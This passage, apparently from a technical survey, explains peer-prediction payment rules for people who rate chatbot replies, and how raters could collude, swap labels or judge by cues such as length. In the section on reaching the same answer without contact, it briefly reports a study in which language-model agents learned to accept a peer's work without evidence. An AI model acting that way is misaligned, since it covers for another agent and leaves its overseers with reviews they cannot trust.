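points per item. (Their proof leaves out the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the conclusions.) Ana and Ben's figures fit raters who are right 89% of the time when 76% of replies are truly acceptable. If 99% of replies were acceptable, equally careful raters would expect only about 0.012 points. An organiser testing a chatbot that rarely goes wrong would therefore have to set a very high price per point to make careful reading worthwhile.

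At $1 a point, reading a reply adds 22 cents to Ana's expected pay, compared with about 3 cents under the peer-prediction payments in the previous section. Most of the difference comes from the beliefs assumed in the two examples. Here, a rater who likes a reply thinks there is an 86% chance that the other rater likes it too, and one who dislikes it puts that chance at 33%. In the reply poll, those figures were 70% and 60%. With those beliefs, an honest rater would expect about 0.044 points, or 4.4 cents, under this section's rule.

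Because a single reply can score −1, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment so that nobody owes money. At $1 a point, a rater who never reads anything would then earn $1 per reply, and an honest rater would earn $1.22.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more if raters treat all the items alike. This improves on the rules for single questions, under which raters could earn more by agreeing to say "no" to everything than by being honest. Careless answering is still an equilibrium, since Ana gains nothing by reading if Ben answers at random, but it earns zero. They also show that it stops being an equilibrium if Ana has any chance of being scored against a trusted rater who answers honestly. The incentive may be tiny, though. If that chance is 1% and everyone else is careless, Ana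 earns about a fifth of a cent by reading a reply, at $1 a point.

### Rating scales

The same rule can go wrong when raters choose from more than two grades. Suppose honest raters call 20% of replies unacceptable, 30% poor and 50% good. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often two raters give each pair of grades to the same reply than they would by chance.

| | Ben: unacceptable | Ben: poor | Ben: good |
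|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: unacceptable | +6 | +2 | −8 |
| Ana: poor | +2 | +5 | −7 |
| Ana: good | −8 | −7 | +15 |

Under a rule that pays for exact matches, honest raters earn the sum of the diagonal, or 0.26 points. But when one rater finds a reply unacceptable, the other is more likely than usual to find it poor. If Ana and Ben both say "poor" whenever they think "unacceptable" or "poor", their answers match in these cases too, and they earn 0.30 points. The organiser pays more and can no longer tell the two grades apart.

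Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, checked how common the problem is, using 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another's work on 104 questions. Paying for exact matches is safe when every pair of different grades occurs less often than it would by chance. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades met this condition, and none of those with four or five did.

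Their remedy, the correlated agreement rule, treats two grades as matching if they occur together more often than chance. "Unacceptable" and "poor" therefore count as a match here, while "poor" and "good" do not. As before, the organiser adds a point for a match on a shared reply and deducts one for a match on two different replies. An honest pair now expects 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.30 points. Nobody can do better, because this total includes every positive number in the table and none of the negative ones. Any rater who ignores the replies averages zero, because each row and column of the table sums to zero.

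The organiser only needs to know which numbers are positive. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a version that works with two people and two questions. When honest answers to yes/no questions match more often than chance, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

However, honest reporting may only tie for the highest score. In this example, Ana and Ben still earn 0.30 points if they merge "unacceptable" and "poor", since the rule treats the two grades identically. Shnayder and colleagues accept such ties because raters must still form an opinion to merge the grades, and once they have formed one, they have little reason to misreport it. The tie may matter more to a developer who needs to separate poor replies from unacceptable ones. Longer scales often avoid it because each grade is positively correlated with a different set of grades. If a 2 is positively correlated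 with 1, 2 and 3 but a 1 only with 1 and 2, a rater who reports every 2 as a 1 loses the matches with 3. In the course data, roughly half of the questions had no two grades with the same pattern. Shnayder and colleagues also prove that no rule of this kind that uses only the signs of the correlations can separate the grades that share a pattern in the other half.

If the organiser doesn't know the signs of the correlations, it can estimate them from the answers. It splits the questions at random into two halves, then uses the correlations in each half to decide what counts as a match in the other. Raters can gain little by distorting the estimate, because even if they could choose what counts as a match, they would earn the most by choosing the true pattern and answering honestly. The method can need a lot of data, since the number of questions required grows with the cube of the number of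 grades. Other things equal, a five-point scale could require about 16 times as many questions as a yes/no scale.

### Paying more for rare answers

The peer truth serum for crowdsourcing (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) pays only for exact matches, and pays more when the matching answer is rare. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic payment as 1/R for matching on an answer that raters usually give with frequency R, and nothing for a mismatch. The crowdsourcing version calculates R from other people's answers to similar questions and subtracts one point from every score so that careless raters average zero.

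For Ana and Ben, a match on "yes" earns 1/0.7 = 1.43 points before the subtraction, and a match on "no" earns 1/0.3 = 3.33. If Ana likes a reply, she expects 0.86 × 1.43 = 1.22 points from answering "yes" and 0.14 × 3.33 = 0.48 from "no". If she dislikes it, she expects 2.22 points from "no" and 0.48 from "yes". Someone who always gives the same answer expects one point, which the subtraction removes. The prizes for "yes" and "no" are in the same ratio as in Jurca and Faltings's poll with a public running result. But here the frequency comes from other questions, so nobody has to give a false answer to move a starting value towards the truth.

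The rule's one condition is that people who hold an opinion are more likely than people with a different opinion to find others who hold it. The three-grade example meets this condition, and the rule does separate the two lower grades. A rater who thinks a reply is poor expects 1.56 points from saying so and 1.33 from calling it unacceptable. But pay becomes erratic when some answers are rare. A match on an answer that only 2% of people give is worth 50 points, and the organiser may have to estimate that 2% from a handful of answers.

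### Paying for information

In a 2016 working paper, which Shnayder and colleagues summarise, Kong and Schoenebeck explain many of these rules as ways of paying for mutual information, a measure of how strongly two people's answers depend on each other. It is zero when the answers are independent, and grows as one answer becomes more useful for predicting the other.

One simple way to measure it is to compare the table of joint answers with the table that independent raters would produce. Ana and Ben both say yes to 60% of shared replies, compared with 49% if they answered independently, and the other three entries also differ by 11 points. Adding the four differences and halving the total gives 0.22, the same amount that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays an honest pair.

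Ana cannot increase this score by garbling her answers. Suppose she says yes to half of the replies she dislikes, chosen at random. This moves half of the "no" row of the table into the "yes" row. Ben says no more often than chance in the row she takes from, and less often than chance in the row she adds to, so the differences partly cancel and her score falls to 0.11. The differences can never add up to more than before, because her random choices are unrelated to Ben's opinions. The same holds for the other measures of mutual information that these rules use. However, reversing every answer would not lower her score, because it keeps all the information. This loophole matters when raters coordinate.

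According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), Kong and Schoenebeck's approach covers questions with any finite number of answers and any pattern of dependence between raters. In practice, however, the organiser has to estimate mutual information from a limited number of answers. If two people answer four questions by tossing coins, they will often seem to agree or disagree more than chance, so an estimate from those four questions would overstate the information they share. The general guarantee therefore holds only as the number of questions becomes large.

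In 2020, Kong published a rule that avoids the estimate by using determinants. For yes/no questions, the organiser divides four shared replies into two pairs and gives each pair a value:

- +1 if Ana and Ben agree on both replies, and said yes to one and no to the other;
- −1 if they disagree on both replies, and each said yes to one and no to the other;
- 0 in all other cases.

This value is the determinant of the two-by-two table that counts their answers, and the payment is the product of the two values. For honest raters, each pair has an expected value of 0.22, so the payment averages 0.22 × 0.22 = 0.048 points. When Ana garbles her answers, she multiplies the expected value of each pair by the same number between −1 and 1. This multiplies her average payment by the square of that number, which cannot exceed 1. So no other strategy earns her more on average than honesty, whatever Ben's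 strategy is. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule doesn't guarantee this, because if Ben reversed all his answers, Ana would earn more by reversing hers too.

Kong's rule needs at least twice as many questions as there are possible answers, which means four for yes/no questions and ten for a five-point scale. With only four yes/no replies, honest raters get a payment of exactly zero about 93% of the time. With ten replies on a five-point scale, the payment can differ from zero only if Ana uses all five grades in each group of five replies, which happens at most about once in 680 times. An organiser would therefore want many more questions than the minimum, or would have to pay very large sums very rarely.

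### When pay is not proportional to the score

All these guarantees concern a rater's average score. They apply to pay only if it rises in proportion to the score and raters don't mind risk. But an organiser may instead pay a bonus only to raters above a certain score, or stop giving work to raters who score too low. Zhang and colleagues show that answering honestly is then not always a rater's best strategy.

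Suppose Ana and Ben both judge the same two replies, and the organiser scores Ana by correlated agreement. For each reply, she earns a reward if her answer matches Ben's answer to that reply and a deduction if it matches his answer to the other one. The organiser then averages her two scores. If both are honest, Ana's average is 1 with probability 24%, −1 with probability 2%, and 0 otherwise. If she always says yes, the rewards and deductions cancel and she always scores 0. Honesty is better on average, with an expected score of 0.22. But if the organiser dismisses anyone who scores −1, Ana has a 2% chance of being dismissed if she is honest and no chance if she always says yes.

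The peer truth serum has the opposite problem, at the top of the score range. It gives its highest score for matching on the rarest answer, which is "no" in this example. If Ana answers honestly, she and Ben both say no on 20% of the replies they share. If she always says no, they match on 30%. A bonus for the highest score would pay her more for ignoring the replies.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, stochastic dominance. It requires that, when the other raters are honest, an honest rater is at least as likely to reach any score threshold as one who deviates. Honesty is then the best choice for everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however they feel about risk and wherever the organiser sets the threshold. None of the rules Zhang and colleagues examined met this standard without strong assumptions about how raters' opinions are related.

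One way to meet it is to pay by lottery, with the score setting the chance of winning a fixed prize. On a scale from −1 to 1, an average of 0.22 becomes a 61% chance, and an average of 0 becomes a 50% chance. Only the chance of winning matters, so honesty is best for anyone who wants the prize. Miller and colleagues had already suggested such lotteries for raters who dislike risk. But a single lottery discards most of what the organiser has learned about a rater. Under output agreement with 100 questions, it makes the score ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a separate lottery for each recovers part of the loss.

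Their other proposal, enforced agreement, is for yes/no questions. The organiser sets a quota, such as seven yes answers and three no answers in every ten. If Ana says yes nine times, a computer picks two of them at random and changes them to "no" before scoring. Ana then earns a point for each match with Ben. She can't profit from saying yes too often, because the quota fixes how many yes answers count. Saying yes to a reply she dislikes only makes the computer more likely to change her yes to "no" on a reply she likes. Zhang and colleagues prove that this satisfies stochastic dominance for any quota if raters' opinions are positively correlated, but it doesn't when there are more than two possible answers.

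A simulation compared the rules using 50 raters and 500 tasks, with five raters judging each task. When the organiser paid a bonus to raters above a threshold, enforced agreement needed the smallest budget to bring raters to a given level of effort. The simulated raters chose their effort to maximise expected pay minus the cost of effort. The simulation therefore compares the rules' costs if people respond as the theory predicts, but it doesn't test whether they do.

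### Comparing two replies

Chance agreement is easier to handle when raters choose the better of two replies. If the organiser puts the replies in random order for each rater, a rater who always chooses the left one agrees with an honest rater exactly half the time. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the organiser can then pay for simple agreement. Raters gain a point for each pair of replies they put in the same order as another rater and lose one for each pair they put in the opposite order. If Ana ranks three replies A, B, C and Ben ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1.

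The rule satisfies stochastic dominance under three conditions. Before reading, raters must have no reason to expect one reply to be better than another. Their judgements must not depend on how the replies are labelled. Each rater must also be more likely to put two replies in their true order than in the reverse. Ana's own ranking is then her best guess at Ben's. When raters judge different sets of replies, the organiser has to score each rater against one other rater chosen at random, because adding up scores against several can break the guarantee.

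Everyone could still agree to submit the same fixed ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the replies for each rater, so that there is no common "first reply" to agree on. If raters can't identify the replies by other means, no strategy pays more than honesty on average. Rephrasing is risky, though, because raters may be judging the wording.

Chen and colleagues' model allows some raters to be less accurate than others but assumes that all of them are trying to find the same true order. This assumption often fails for AI feedback. A rater who prefers short replies but knows most people prefer long ones would expect to earn more by choosing the long one. They tested the rule on simulated rankings and on an existing dataset of people's preferences among kinds of sushi, so they didn't observe how people behave when the rule decides their pay.

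Ranking several replies takes more work than comparing two, and the rule needs different raters to judge the same pairs. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier method, the bonus-penalty payment, for projects where raters judge few of the same pairs. It scores a rater who compared A and B by checking their answer against those of two other people who judged related pairs, such as A with C and B with C. If A is better than B, it should beat C more often than B does.

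The proposal by Manyika and colleagues from 2025, called Acyclic Peer Agreement, is also meant for pairwise comparisons. In their model, raters choose both how much effort to make and whether to report what they find, and the other assumptions mirror those that developers use to fit reward models. They name three properties that a good payment rule should have:

- "uninformed equilibrium incompatibility", which by its name should rule out equilibria in which raters answer without looking at the replies;
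- "ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility", a version of the requirement that honesty be a rater's best choice when others are honest;
- "effort competitiveness", which concerns whether effort pays.

The workshop abstract gives neither exact definitions nor the payment formula, and no later version with the hoped-for proofs seems to have appeared. For now, Chen and colleagues' rule for comparisons is better supported.

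### What the raters and replies must be like

The rules for single questions require knowledge or predictions of respondents' beliefs. The rules in this section instead rely on assumptions about the replies and the raters, only some of which an organiser can check.

The replies must look alike before anyone reads them. Suppose half of the users' requests are harmless and half are dangerous. Honest raters accept 95% of the replies to harmless requests and 45% of the replies to dangerous ones. They still accept 70% overall and agree on 80% of shared replies. Ana reads only the requests, and says yes to every harmless one and no to every dangerous one. She agrees with Ben, an honest rater, 75% of the time on shared replies and 50% on different ones. Her score is the difference, 0.25, which is more than the 0.22 she would get by reading the replies.

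The organiser can prevent this by calculating the deduction from replies to the same kind of request. Ana's shortcut then earns nothing. Honest raters also earn less, because the organiser no longer pays for agreement that could be predicted from the request alone. If they agree on 92% of harmless cases and 68% of dangerous ones, their average score drops from 0.22 to about 0.10. The organiser also has to think of every such distinction in advance, and raters who see hundreds of replies may notice some that it missed.

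The payment rule also relies on raters using the same strategy for every reply. If Ana and Ben could both say yes to odd-numbered replies and no to even-numbered ones, they would always agree when judging the same reply, but only half the time when their answers to different replies were compared. They would score 0.50 without reading anything. Shnayder and colleagues prove that showing each rater the replies in a separate random order removes the advantage of varying one's strategy. Like Chen and colleagues' shuffling, this works only if raters can't recognise the replies by something other than their position.

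Another assumption is that raters have broadly the same standards. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that everyone who makes an effort is right more often than not. Someone who, like the others, accepts 70% of replies but agrees with them on only half would score 0.50 − 0.58 = −0.08 by answering honestly. They would do better to guess what the others think, or to leave. If the poll is meant to find out how opinions differ, the payment would then suppress some of the answers the organiser most needs.

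Finally, raters must have no reason to agree other than the reply itself. If they all judge by length, or copy ratings from the same language model, they may earn more than careful readers would. Dasgupta and Ghosh exclude deliberate collusion by assuming that raters don't know who else is judging the same items.

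## How respondents can earn more by coordinating than by answering honestly

The cheapest peer-prediction payments for the reply poll are $1.30 for matching another respondent on "no", 70 cents for matching on "yes" and nothing for a mismatch. Honest respondents earn 50 cents on average. They could each earn $1.30 by all agreeing to say "no", or 70 cents by all agreeing to say "yes", without having to read the chatbot's reply.

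Neither agreement needs enforcing, since anyone who broke it alone would earn nothing.

### Why some false answer always pays more

The organiser can change which false answer pays best. Under the logarithmic payments for the same poll, honesty pays $2.63 on average, so respondents would gain by all answering "yes", which pays $3.90, and lose by all answering "no", which pays $1.30.

But the organiser cannot make both agreements unprofitable if it scores each answer against a single reference report. Jurca and Faltings (2005), in *Enforcing Truthful Strategies in Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, showed that every truthful rule of this kind for yes/no questions has an equilibrium with false answers that pays more than honesty. The argument, which Jurca and Faltings restated in 2009, can be put in two steps:

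1. Approvers differ from objectors only in expecting more yes answers from others. To make both groups honest, the organiser must pay more for "yes" than for "no" when the reference report is yes, and more for "no" when it is no. This makes each unanimous answer an equilibrium.
2. Honest respondents sometimes disagree, and then they earn less than they would have earned by matching. Their average fee is therefore lower than if they always matched. Someone who always matched would earn an average of the two unanimous fees, which can't be more than the larger one. At least one unanimous answer must therefore pay more than honesty.

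Scoring each answer against several people doesn't by itself stop respondents from earning more by coordinating. Jurca and Faltings prove that the cheapest truthful payments reward an answer only if every reference report agrees with it. With three reference reports and a 10-cent margin for honesty, the reply poll would pay $2.75 for a unanimous "no" and 59 cents for a unanimous "yes". Honest respondents would earn 23 cents on average, so the organiser would spend less than half as much as before. But agreeing to say "no" would pay almost twelve times as much as honesty. An organiser with several reference reports can choose payments that don't reward unanimity, but they cost more.

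### Who colludes, and what they can arrange

Jurca and Faltings classify collusion by whether all or only some respondents take part, whether the colluders all follow the same strategy, and whether they can pay one another. They count six kinds, leaving out groups whose members can pay one another but all follow the same strategy, since people who can arrange payments can presumably also arrange to give different answers.

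| Who colludes | Strategies | Side payments | Example in the reply poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Same | No | A forum post persuades all respondents to say "no" |
| Everyone | Different | No | The organiser doesn't pay for unanimous polls, so respondents take turns to say "yes" while the rest say "no" |
| Some | Same | No | A tenth of respondents follow the forum post and the rest are honest |
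| Some | Different | No | Friends know which of them will be scored against each other; some pairs say "no" and others say "yes" |
| Some | Different | Yes | One person controls three of the five accounts in a small poll |
| Everyone | Different | Yes | One person controls all five accounts |

Collusion is easy to arrange when everyone uses the same strategy, because colluders only need to read one public post, which they can do anonymously. If they use different strategies, someone has to assign roles and know who the colluders are, which leaves a trace that the organiser might find.

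Taking turns as the lone dissenter is less profitable than unanimity but still pays. If four of five respondents say "no" and one says "yes", each of the four has a three-in-four chance of matching the reference report and earns 97.5 cents on average. The fifth earns nothing, but if the respondents rotate that role, all five average 78 cents per reply.

A small group gains less. If a tenth of respondents in a large poll always say "no" and the rest answer honestly, each colluder expects 52 cents, 2 cents more than in an honest poll. Colluders also avoid the reading. If half the respondents collude, each colluder expects 87 cents. Friends who know that they will be scored against each other can expect $1.30 if both choose "no" and 70 cents if both choose "yes". Using both answers makes their ratings look less suspicious.

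The person with three accounts is carrying out what computer scientists call a sybil attack. If each account's reference report is drawn at random from the other four answers, two of those four are her own. If she answers "no" from all three accounts, she can expect to earn $2.60 in total, whereas three honest people would expect $1.50 between them. She can also let one account lose money if this raises the total. Jurca and Faltings note that this is less attractive when the reward is reputation, since ten Slashdot users with bad karma are worth less than one with good karma, but AI raters earn money, which adds up across accounts.

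### Coalitions that payments cannot deter

No payment rule can deter collusion if all the respondents take part and can pay one another. Under any rule, some combination of answers earns the group the highest total. The group can submit that combination whatever its members think, and compensate anyone who loses by it. In a five-person poll about an AI reply, the group earns $6.50 if everyone answers "no", compared with $2.50 if everyone answers honestly. The organiser could pay the same total for every combination, but the group would then have no reason to read the reply.

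Respondents are unlikely to coordinate in an open poll of thousands, because some won't know about the scheme and others will refuse on principle. Coordination seems more likely when five people rate each reply and the same labour supplier provides all five. A supplier that takes a share of its raters' fees would also have a motive to organise it.

Payment rules face another limit when more than half the respondents collude, even without side payments. Jurca and Faltings proved that no rule can then make honesty the best choice for each colluder whatever the other colluders do, even if everyone outside the coalition is honest. Suppose Ana is one of three colluders in a five-person poll, and the organiser compares her answer with those of the other two colluders and two honest people. If she likes the reply, the other colluders answer the way someone who dislikes it would expect two honest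 people to answer. If she dislikes it, they answer the way someone who likes it would expect. Her expectations about the four answers taken together are the same in both cases, so the same answer pays her best whether or not she likes the reply.

Even a majority may fail to collude, since honesty may still be Ana's best choice if her friends answer honestly too. But the organiser can no longer promise her that honesty is safe whatever they do. When less than half of the respondents collude, the organiser can usually make that promise, at some extra cost.

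If respondents tell one another their answers after forming their opinions, no rule can give all of them a strict incentive to be honest. Suppose Ana learns that three of the four other people in the reply poll will say yes. Her chance of a "yes" reference report is 75%, which is above the break-even share of 65%, so "yes" pays best even if she dislikes the reply. Her own opinion was useful only for predicting the others' answers, which she now knows. Raters who chat while they work could end up in this position without intending to cheat, so this limit may matter more in practice than the coalition of everyone.

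### Agreeing on a single answer

Giving the same answer every time is the simplest form of collusion. Jurca and Faltings describe how players of the ESP image-labelling game could have agreed to type "a" or "the". One popular blog post would have been enough to spread the idea. The designers could partly prevent this by banning words that players had already confirmed for an image, but a poll organiser can't ban "no" from a yes/no poll.

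If everyone says "no", every reply gets 0% approval, good or bad. The organiser can easily notice this over a hundred replies, but not over one. With the beliefs assumed in the reply poll, five honest people would all say "yes" about 20% of the time and all say "no" about 1.6% of the time, so a single unanimous "yes" is hardly evidence of collusion. Answers that arrive too quickly for anyone to have read the reply are a better sign, though respondents can wait before clicking.

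Even an obvious pattern can have an innocent explanation. *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2005) mentions that 99.1% of feedback on eBay was positive. Most trades may have gone well, or buyers may have settled on positive feedback as the safe answer. Buyers had a reason to do so that was unrelated to fees, since sellers often responded to a negative report with one of their own.

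People do manipulate evaluations when they can gain from it. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys studies of people who judge one another while competing for a prize. Employees gave coworkers lower grades when competing for promotion, and entrepreneurs competing for loans favoured friends and family. These people had more at stake than a rater who earns 50 cents a reply, and most could gain without a partner. The studies show that people are willing to give false evaluations, but provide little evidence of how often paid raters would coordinate.

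Colluding is probably worthwhile only if respondents can use the same agreement for many AI replies. Under the payment rules that compare answers across questions, giving the same answer every time scores zero, so colluders need answers that vary from reply to reply.

### Reaching the same answer without contact

Respondents can also converge on one answer without discussing it. Suppose 8% of people in a large reply poll always say "no", perhaps because they dislike chatbots, and the other respondents realise this. An approver who used to expect 70% yes answers now expects 0.92 × 70% = 64.4%. This is below the break-even share of 65%, so the approver now expects to earn more by saying "no", despite liking the reply. If approvers start to say "no", the expected share of yes answers falls further, until everybody says "no" and earns $1.30.

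Approvers start switching to "no" when they believe that more than about 7% of respondents always say "no". Objectors start switching to "yes" when they believe that more than 12.5% always say "yes". Increasing both prizes in proportion doesn't change these thresholds. The organiser can raise the 7% threshold by changing the ratio between the prizes, but this reduces the 12.5% threshold, so the lower of the two can't exceed about 9%.

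These thresholds are low because approvers and objectors expect such similar results. In Jurca and Faltings's plumber example, expectations are further apart: satisfied customers expect 87% of others to be satisfied, while dissatisfied customers expect 39%. With the prizes Jurca and Faltings calculate, honesty stops paying only when about 28% of customers always complain or 39% always praise. A question is therefore also safer from collusion when people's own opinions strongly affect what they expect others to think.

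Real respondents would probably not react at 8%, where an approver gains only about a cent by switching. The gain grows much larger as more people switch. If half of respondents always say "no", an approver expects 85 cents from "no" and 25 cents from "yes". The payment table may also give people the idea of switching, since anyone can see that $1.30 is more than 70 cents and guess that others have noticed. *PROVE* (2026) describes a similar change in language-model agents, which learned from feedback to accept a peer's work without evidence, though the game they played was not a paid poll.

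The organiser would see approval move towards 0% or 100% over days or weeks, but a change in respondents' standards or a decline in the chatbot's quality could also explain the shift. Putting some old replies back into the poll would rule out a decline in the chatbot. Even then, the organiser would have no messages to find and no ringleader to exclude, and each respondent could truthfully say that they had never agreed to anything.

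### Swapping yes and no

Respondents who relabel their answers still read the reply and form an opinion, but they all report the opposite. If two thirds of them like the reply, the poll shows that one third do. The answers contain as much information as honest ones, and an organiser who knew about the swap could reverse it.

Under the cheap payments for the reply poll, swapping would earn people 70 cents on average, because the large group of approvers would now collect the larger prize for matching on "no". But the agreement wouldn't last. An objector is supposed to say "yes", but expects 60% of the others to be approvers and therefore to say "no". The objector thus expects to earn 28 cents by saying "yes" and 78 cents by saying "no". Objectors would soon switch to "no", and everyone would give the same answer.

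*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) gives a general test for yes/no questions when the organiser knows the prior. A swap is stable only if the break-even share of yes answers is at least the share of objectors that approvers expect and at most the share that objectors expect. In the reply poll, that range is 30% to 40% and the break-even share is 65%, so a swap is not stable. The paper's full list of equilibria includes seven for this poll, some of which have people answering partly at random. Only the two in which everyone gives the same answer pay more than honesty.

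The swap is harder to exclude when the organiser doesn't know respondents' beliefs. In a separate paper, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that no rule can then guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than every relabelling. Their argument compares situations that look identical to the organiser:

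- In one population, two thirds of people are expected to like the reply. In its mirror image, two thirds are expected to dislike it.
- If people in the mirror-image population swap their answers, and their predictions too if the rule asks for them, the organiser receives exactly what honest people in the first population would send. It must therefore pay the same.
- Likewise, swapping in the first population pays the same as honesty in the mirror image.

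If honesty paid strictly more than swapping in both populations, honesty in the first would have to pay both more and less than honesty in the second, which is impossible. So the organiser can at best make swapping and honesty pay the same.

Under the rules for many questions, two raters who both reverse every answer score the same 0.22 points per reply as two honest ones. Output agreement also produces a tie, because reversing all the answers leaves the matches unchanged. Jurca and Faltings's 2005 report lists this reversal among the strategies that pay more than honesty, apparently by mistake.

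Kong and Schoenebeck respond to their own result by arguing that relabelling is unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination. The scores support this argument. If 30% of raters reverse their answers and the rest are honest, those who reverse expect to lose about 0.09 points per reply, and the honest raters expect to gain about 0.09. Reversing pays better only for a rater who believes that more than half of the others will do it too. Even then, it saves no effort, and when the scores tie, the group gains nothing by switching. Among raters who care only about their fee, relabelling is therefore a much smaller danger than agreeing on one answer.

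A shared mistake could have the same effect as collusion, however. If most raters misread a scale on which 1 is the best grade, they would agree with one another and collect their full fees, and the scheme would penalise the few who had read the instructions properly. The organiser could detect the error by including a few replies so bad that no careful rater would approve of them.

### Following a cue that everyone can see

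Raters can give matching answers without reading the replies if they all judge by something visible at a glance, such as length, and say "yes" to long replies and "no" to short ones. They don't need to contact each other to do this. Their answers also vary from reply to reply, as payment rules designed for many questions require. Showing each rater the replies in a different order doesn't stop this strategy, because the order doesn't change a reply's length.

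If half of the replies are long, raters who answer by length score 0.50 points per reply, the same as the pair who answered by odd and even numbers, while honest raters score 0.22. Answering by length scores higher than answering honestly whenever between 13% and 87% of replies are long. In the single-question reply poll, raters who answer by length earn 70 cents for each long reply and $1.30 for each short one, both more than the 50 cents that honest raters earn on average.

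*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that this weakness is general. Its example is students who grade one another's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes without following the argument. In the paper's model, each person can obtain two pieces of information about an item. One reflects the item's quality and takes effort to obtain. The other takes no effort, looks the same to everyone and, in the simplest case, is unrelated to quality.

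These results cover rules that work with three or more people and don't require the organiser to know how opinions are distributed. The organiser sees only the answers, so it can't tell whether respondents based them on careful opinion or on the cue. If the rule pays more for one statistical pattern of answers than for another, answers based on the cue may happen to have the better-paid pattern and careful opinions the worse-paid one. So for any such rule, there are polls in which honesty isn't the best outcome for everyone. When careful reading also takes effort, there are polls in which every respondent is better off if they all follow the cue, because even at equal pay they save the effort of reading.

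These theorems show only that such polls exist, so any particular poll may not be one of them. A cue is a poor substitute for reading the replies if raters disagree about which replies have it or if nearly all of them do. Honest raters also won't necessarily switch to judging by the cue, even if they would all earn more by doing so. If length doesn't help predict the other raters' opinions, the first rater to judge by length scores zero.

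The danger is greater when the cue is partly related to opinion. Suppose honest raters accept 80% of long replies and 60% of short ones. A single rater who goes by length scores 0.10 points per reply against honest colleagues, compared with 0.22 for reading. At $1 a point, reading earns 12 cents more per reply, so anyone who thinks the effort isn't worth 12 cents does better to skip it. Each rater who switches makes length a better predictor of other raters' answers. Once about 23% of raters go by length, doing so pays more than answering honestly, even for people who don't mind reading.

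This makes shared cues the most worrying of the four forms for AI feedback. Respondents can follow them without conspiring, do less work, and still profit under rules that make constant answers unprofitable. A rating suggested by a widely used language model could also serve as a cue.

The results would also look reliable. If 70% of replies are long, the poll shows 70% approval, as it might with honest raters, and the raters agree with one another more than before. An organiser who treats agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that the data had improved. A reward model trained on these answers would learn to score long replies highly, and the chatbot would learn to write them.

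An organiser who suspects that raters are using a cue such as length can check how closely their answers follow it. The organiser can also calculate the deduction for chance agreement separately for long and short replies, as for harmless and dangerous requests. Raters could then switch to another cue, such as bullet points or an apology in the first line. Careful readers may prefer longer replies, so a strong link between length and approval doesn't prove that raters are skipping the text. To find out whether they are, the organiser needs some judgements from people they trust to have read the replies.

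## Designing payments that resist collusion, and what they cost

Respondents who all say "no" can earn more than honest ones because the cheapest payments reward complete agreement. In 2009, Jurca and Faltings proposed rewarding near-agreement instead. The organiser compares each answer with at least three others and pays most when it matches all but one of them. Honest people often split this way, since even a good plumber or chatbot reply leaves somebody dissatisfied, but people who have agreed to give the same answer never receive the highest payment.

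### Paying most for near-agreement

In Jurca and Faltings's example, a plumber has an 80% chance of being good. If the organiser compares each customer's report with one other report, it can pay $2.62 for matching on "bad" and $1.54 for matching on "good". Each customer then expects to earn at least $1 more by being honest than by lying. Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average, but if they all reported "bad" they would earn $2.62 each.

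Suppose four customers report, and the organiser compares each report with the other three. Satisfied and dissatisfied customers expect different reports from the other three.

| Satisfied customers among the other three | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, according to a dissatisfied customer | 41.8% | 23.0% | 11.7% | 23.6% |
| Chance, according to a satisfied customer | 2.6% | 3.9% | 23.6% | 70.0% |

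The organiser pays $12.37 for "bad" if exactly one of the other three says "good", and $6.29 for "good" if exactly two of them do. A dissatisfied customer expects $2.84 from saying "bad" and $0.73 from saying "good". A satisfied customer expects $1.48 from saying "good" and $0.48 from saying "bad". Both expect to earn at least $1 more by answering honestly, and the average fee is $1.82.

If all four say "bad", none of them earns anything. The organiser also pays a token amount to anyone who contradicts three others who agree, so each of the four would earn slightly more by breaking the agreement and saying "good". The same is true in reverse if they all say "good".

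### How a computer finds the payments

Jurca and Faltings calculate these payments by linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest set of numbers that meets a list of conditions. With four customers there are eight unknowns: the payment for each of the two answers when none, one, two or three of the others say "good". The computer minimises the average fee of an honest customer, which is

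P(satisfied) × Σ P(n | satisfied) × pay("good", n) + P(dissatisfied) × Σ P(n | dissatisfied) × pay("bad", n).

Here n is the number of others who say "good", and each sum runs over its possible values. The payments must meet these conditions:

1. A satisfied customer expects at least $1 more from "good" than from "bad" if the others are honest.
2. A dissatisfied customer expects at least $1 more from "bad" than from "good" if the others are honest.
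3. No payment is negative.
4. When the other three all say "good", "bad" pays more.
5. When the other three all say "bad", "good" pays more.
6. If everyone reported the opposite of their opinion, either satisfied or dissatisfied customers would gain by telling the truth.

The last condition can be met in more than one way, so the organiser solves the problem once for each alternative and keeps the cheapest result. This condition also accounts for much of the cost. Without it, payments of $7.11 and $5.42 would be enough and the average fee would be $1.37, but customers would earn $1.57 if they all reversed their answers.

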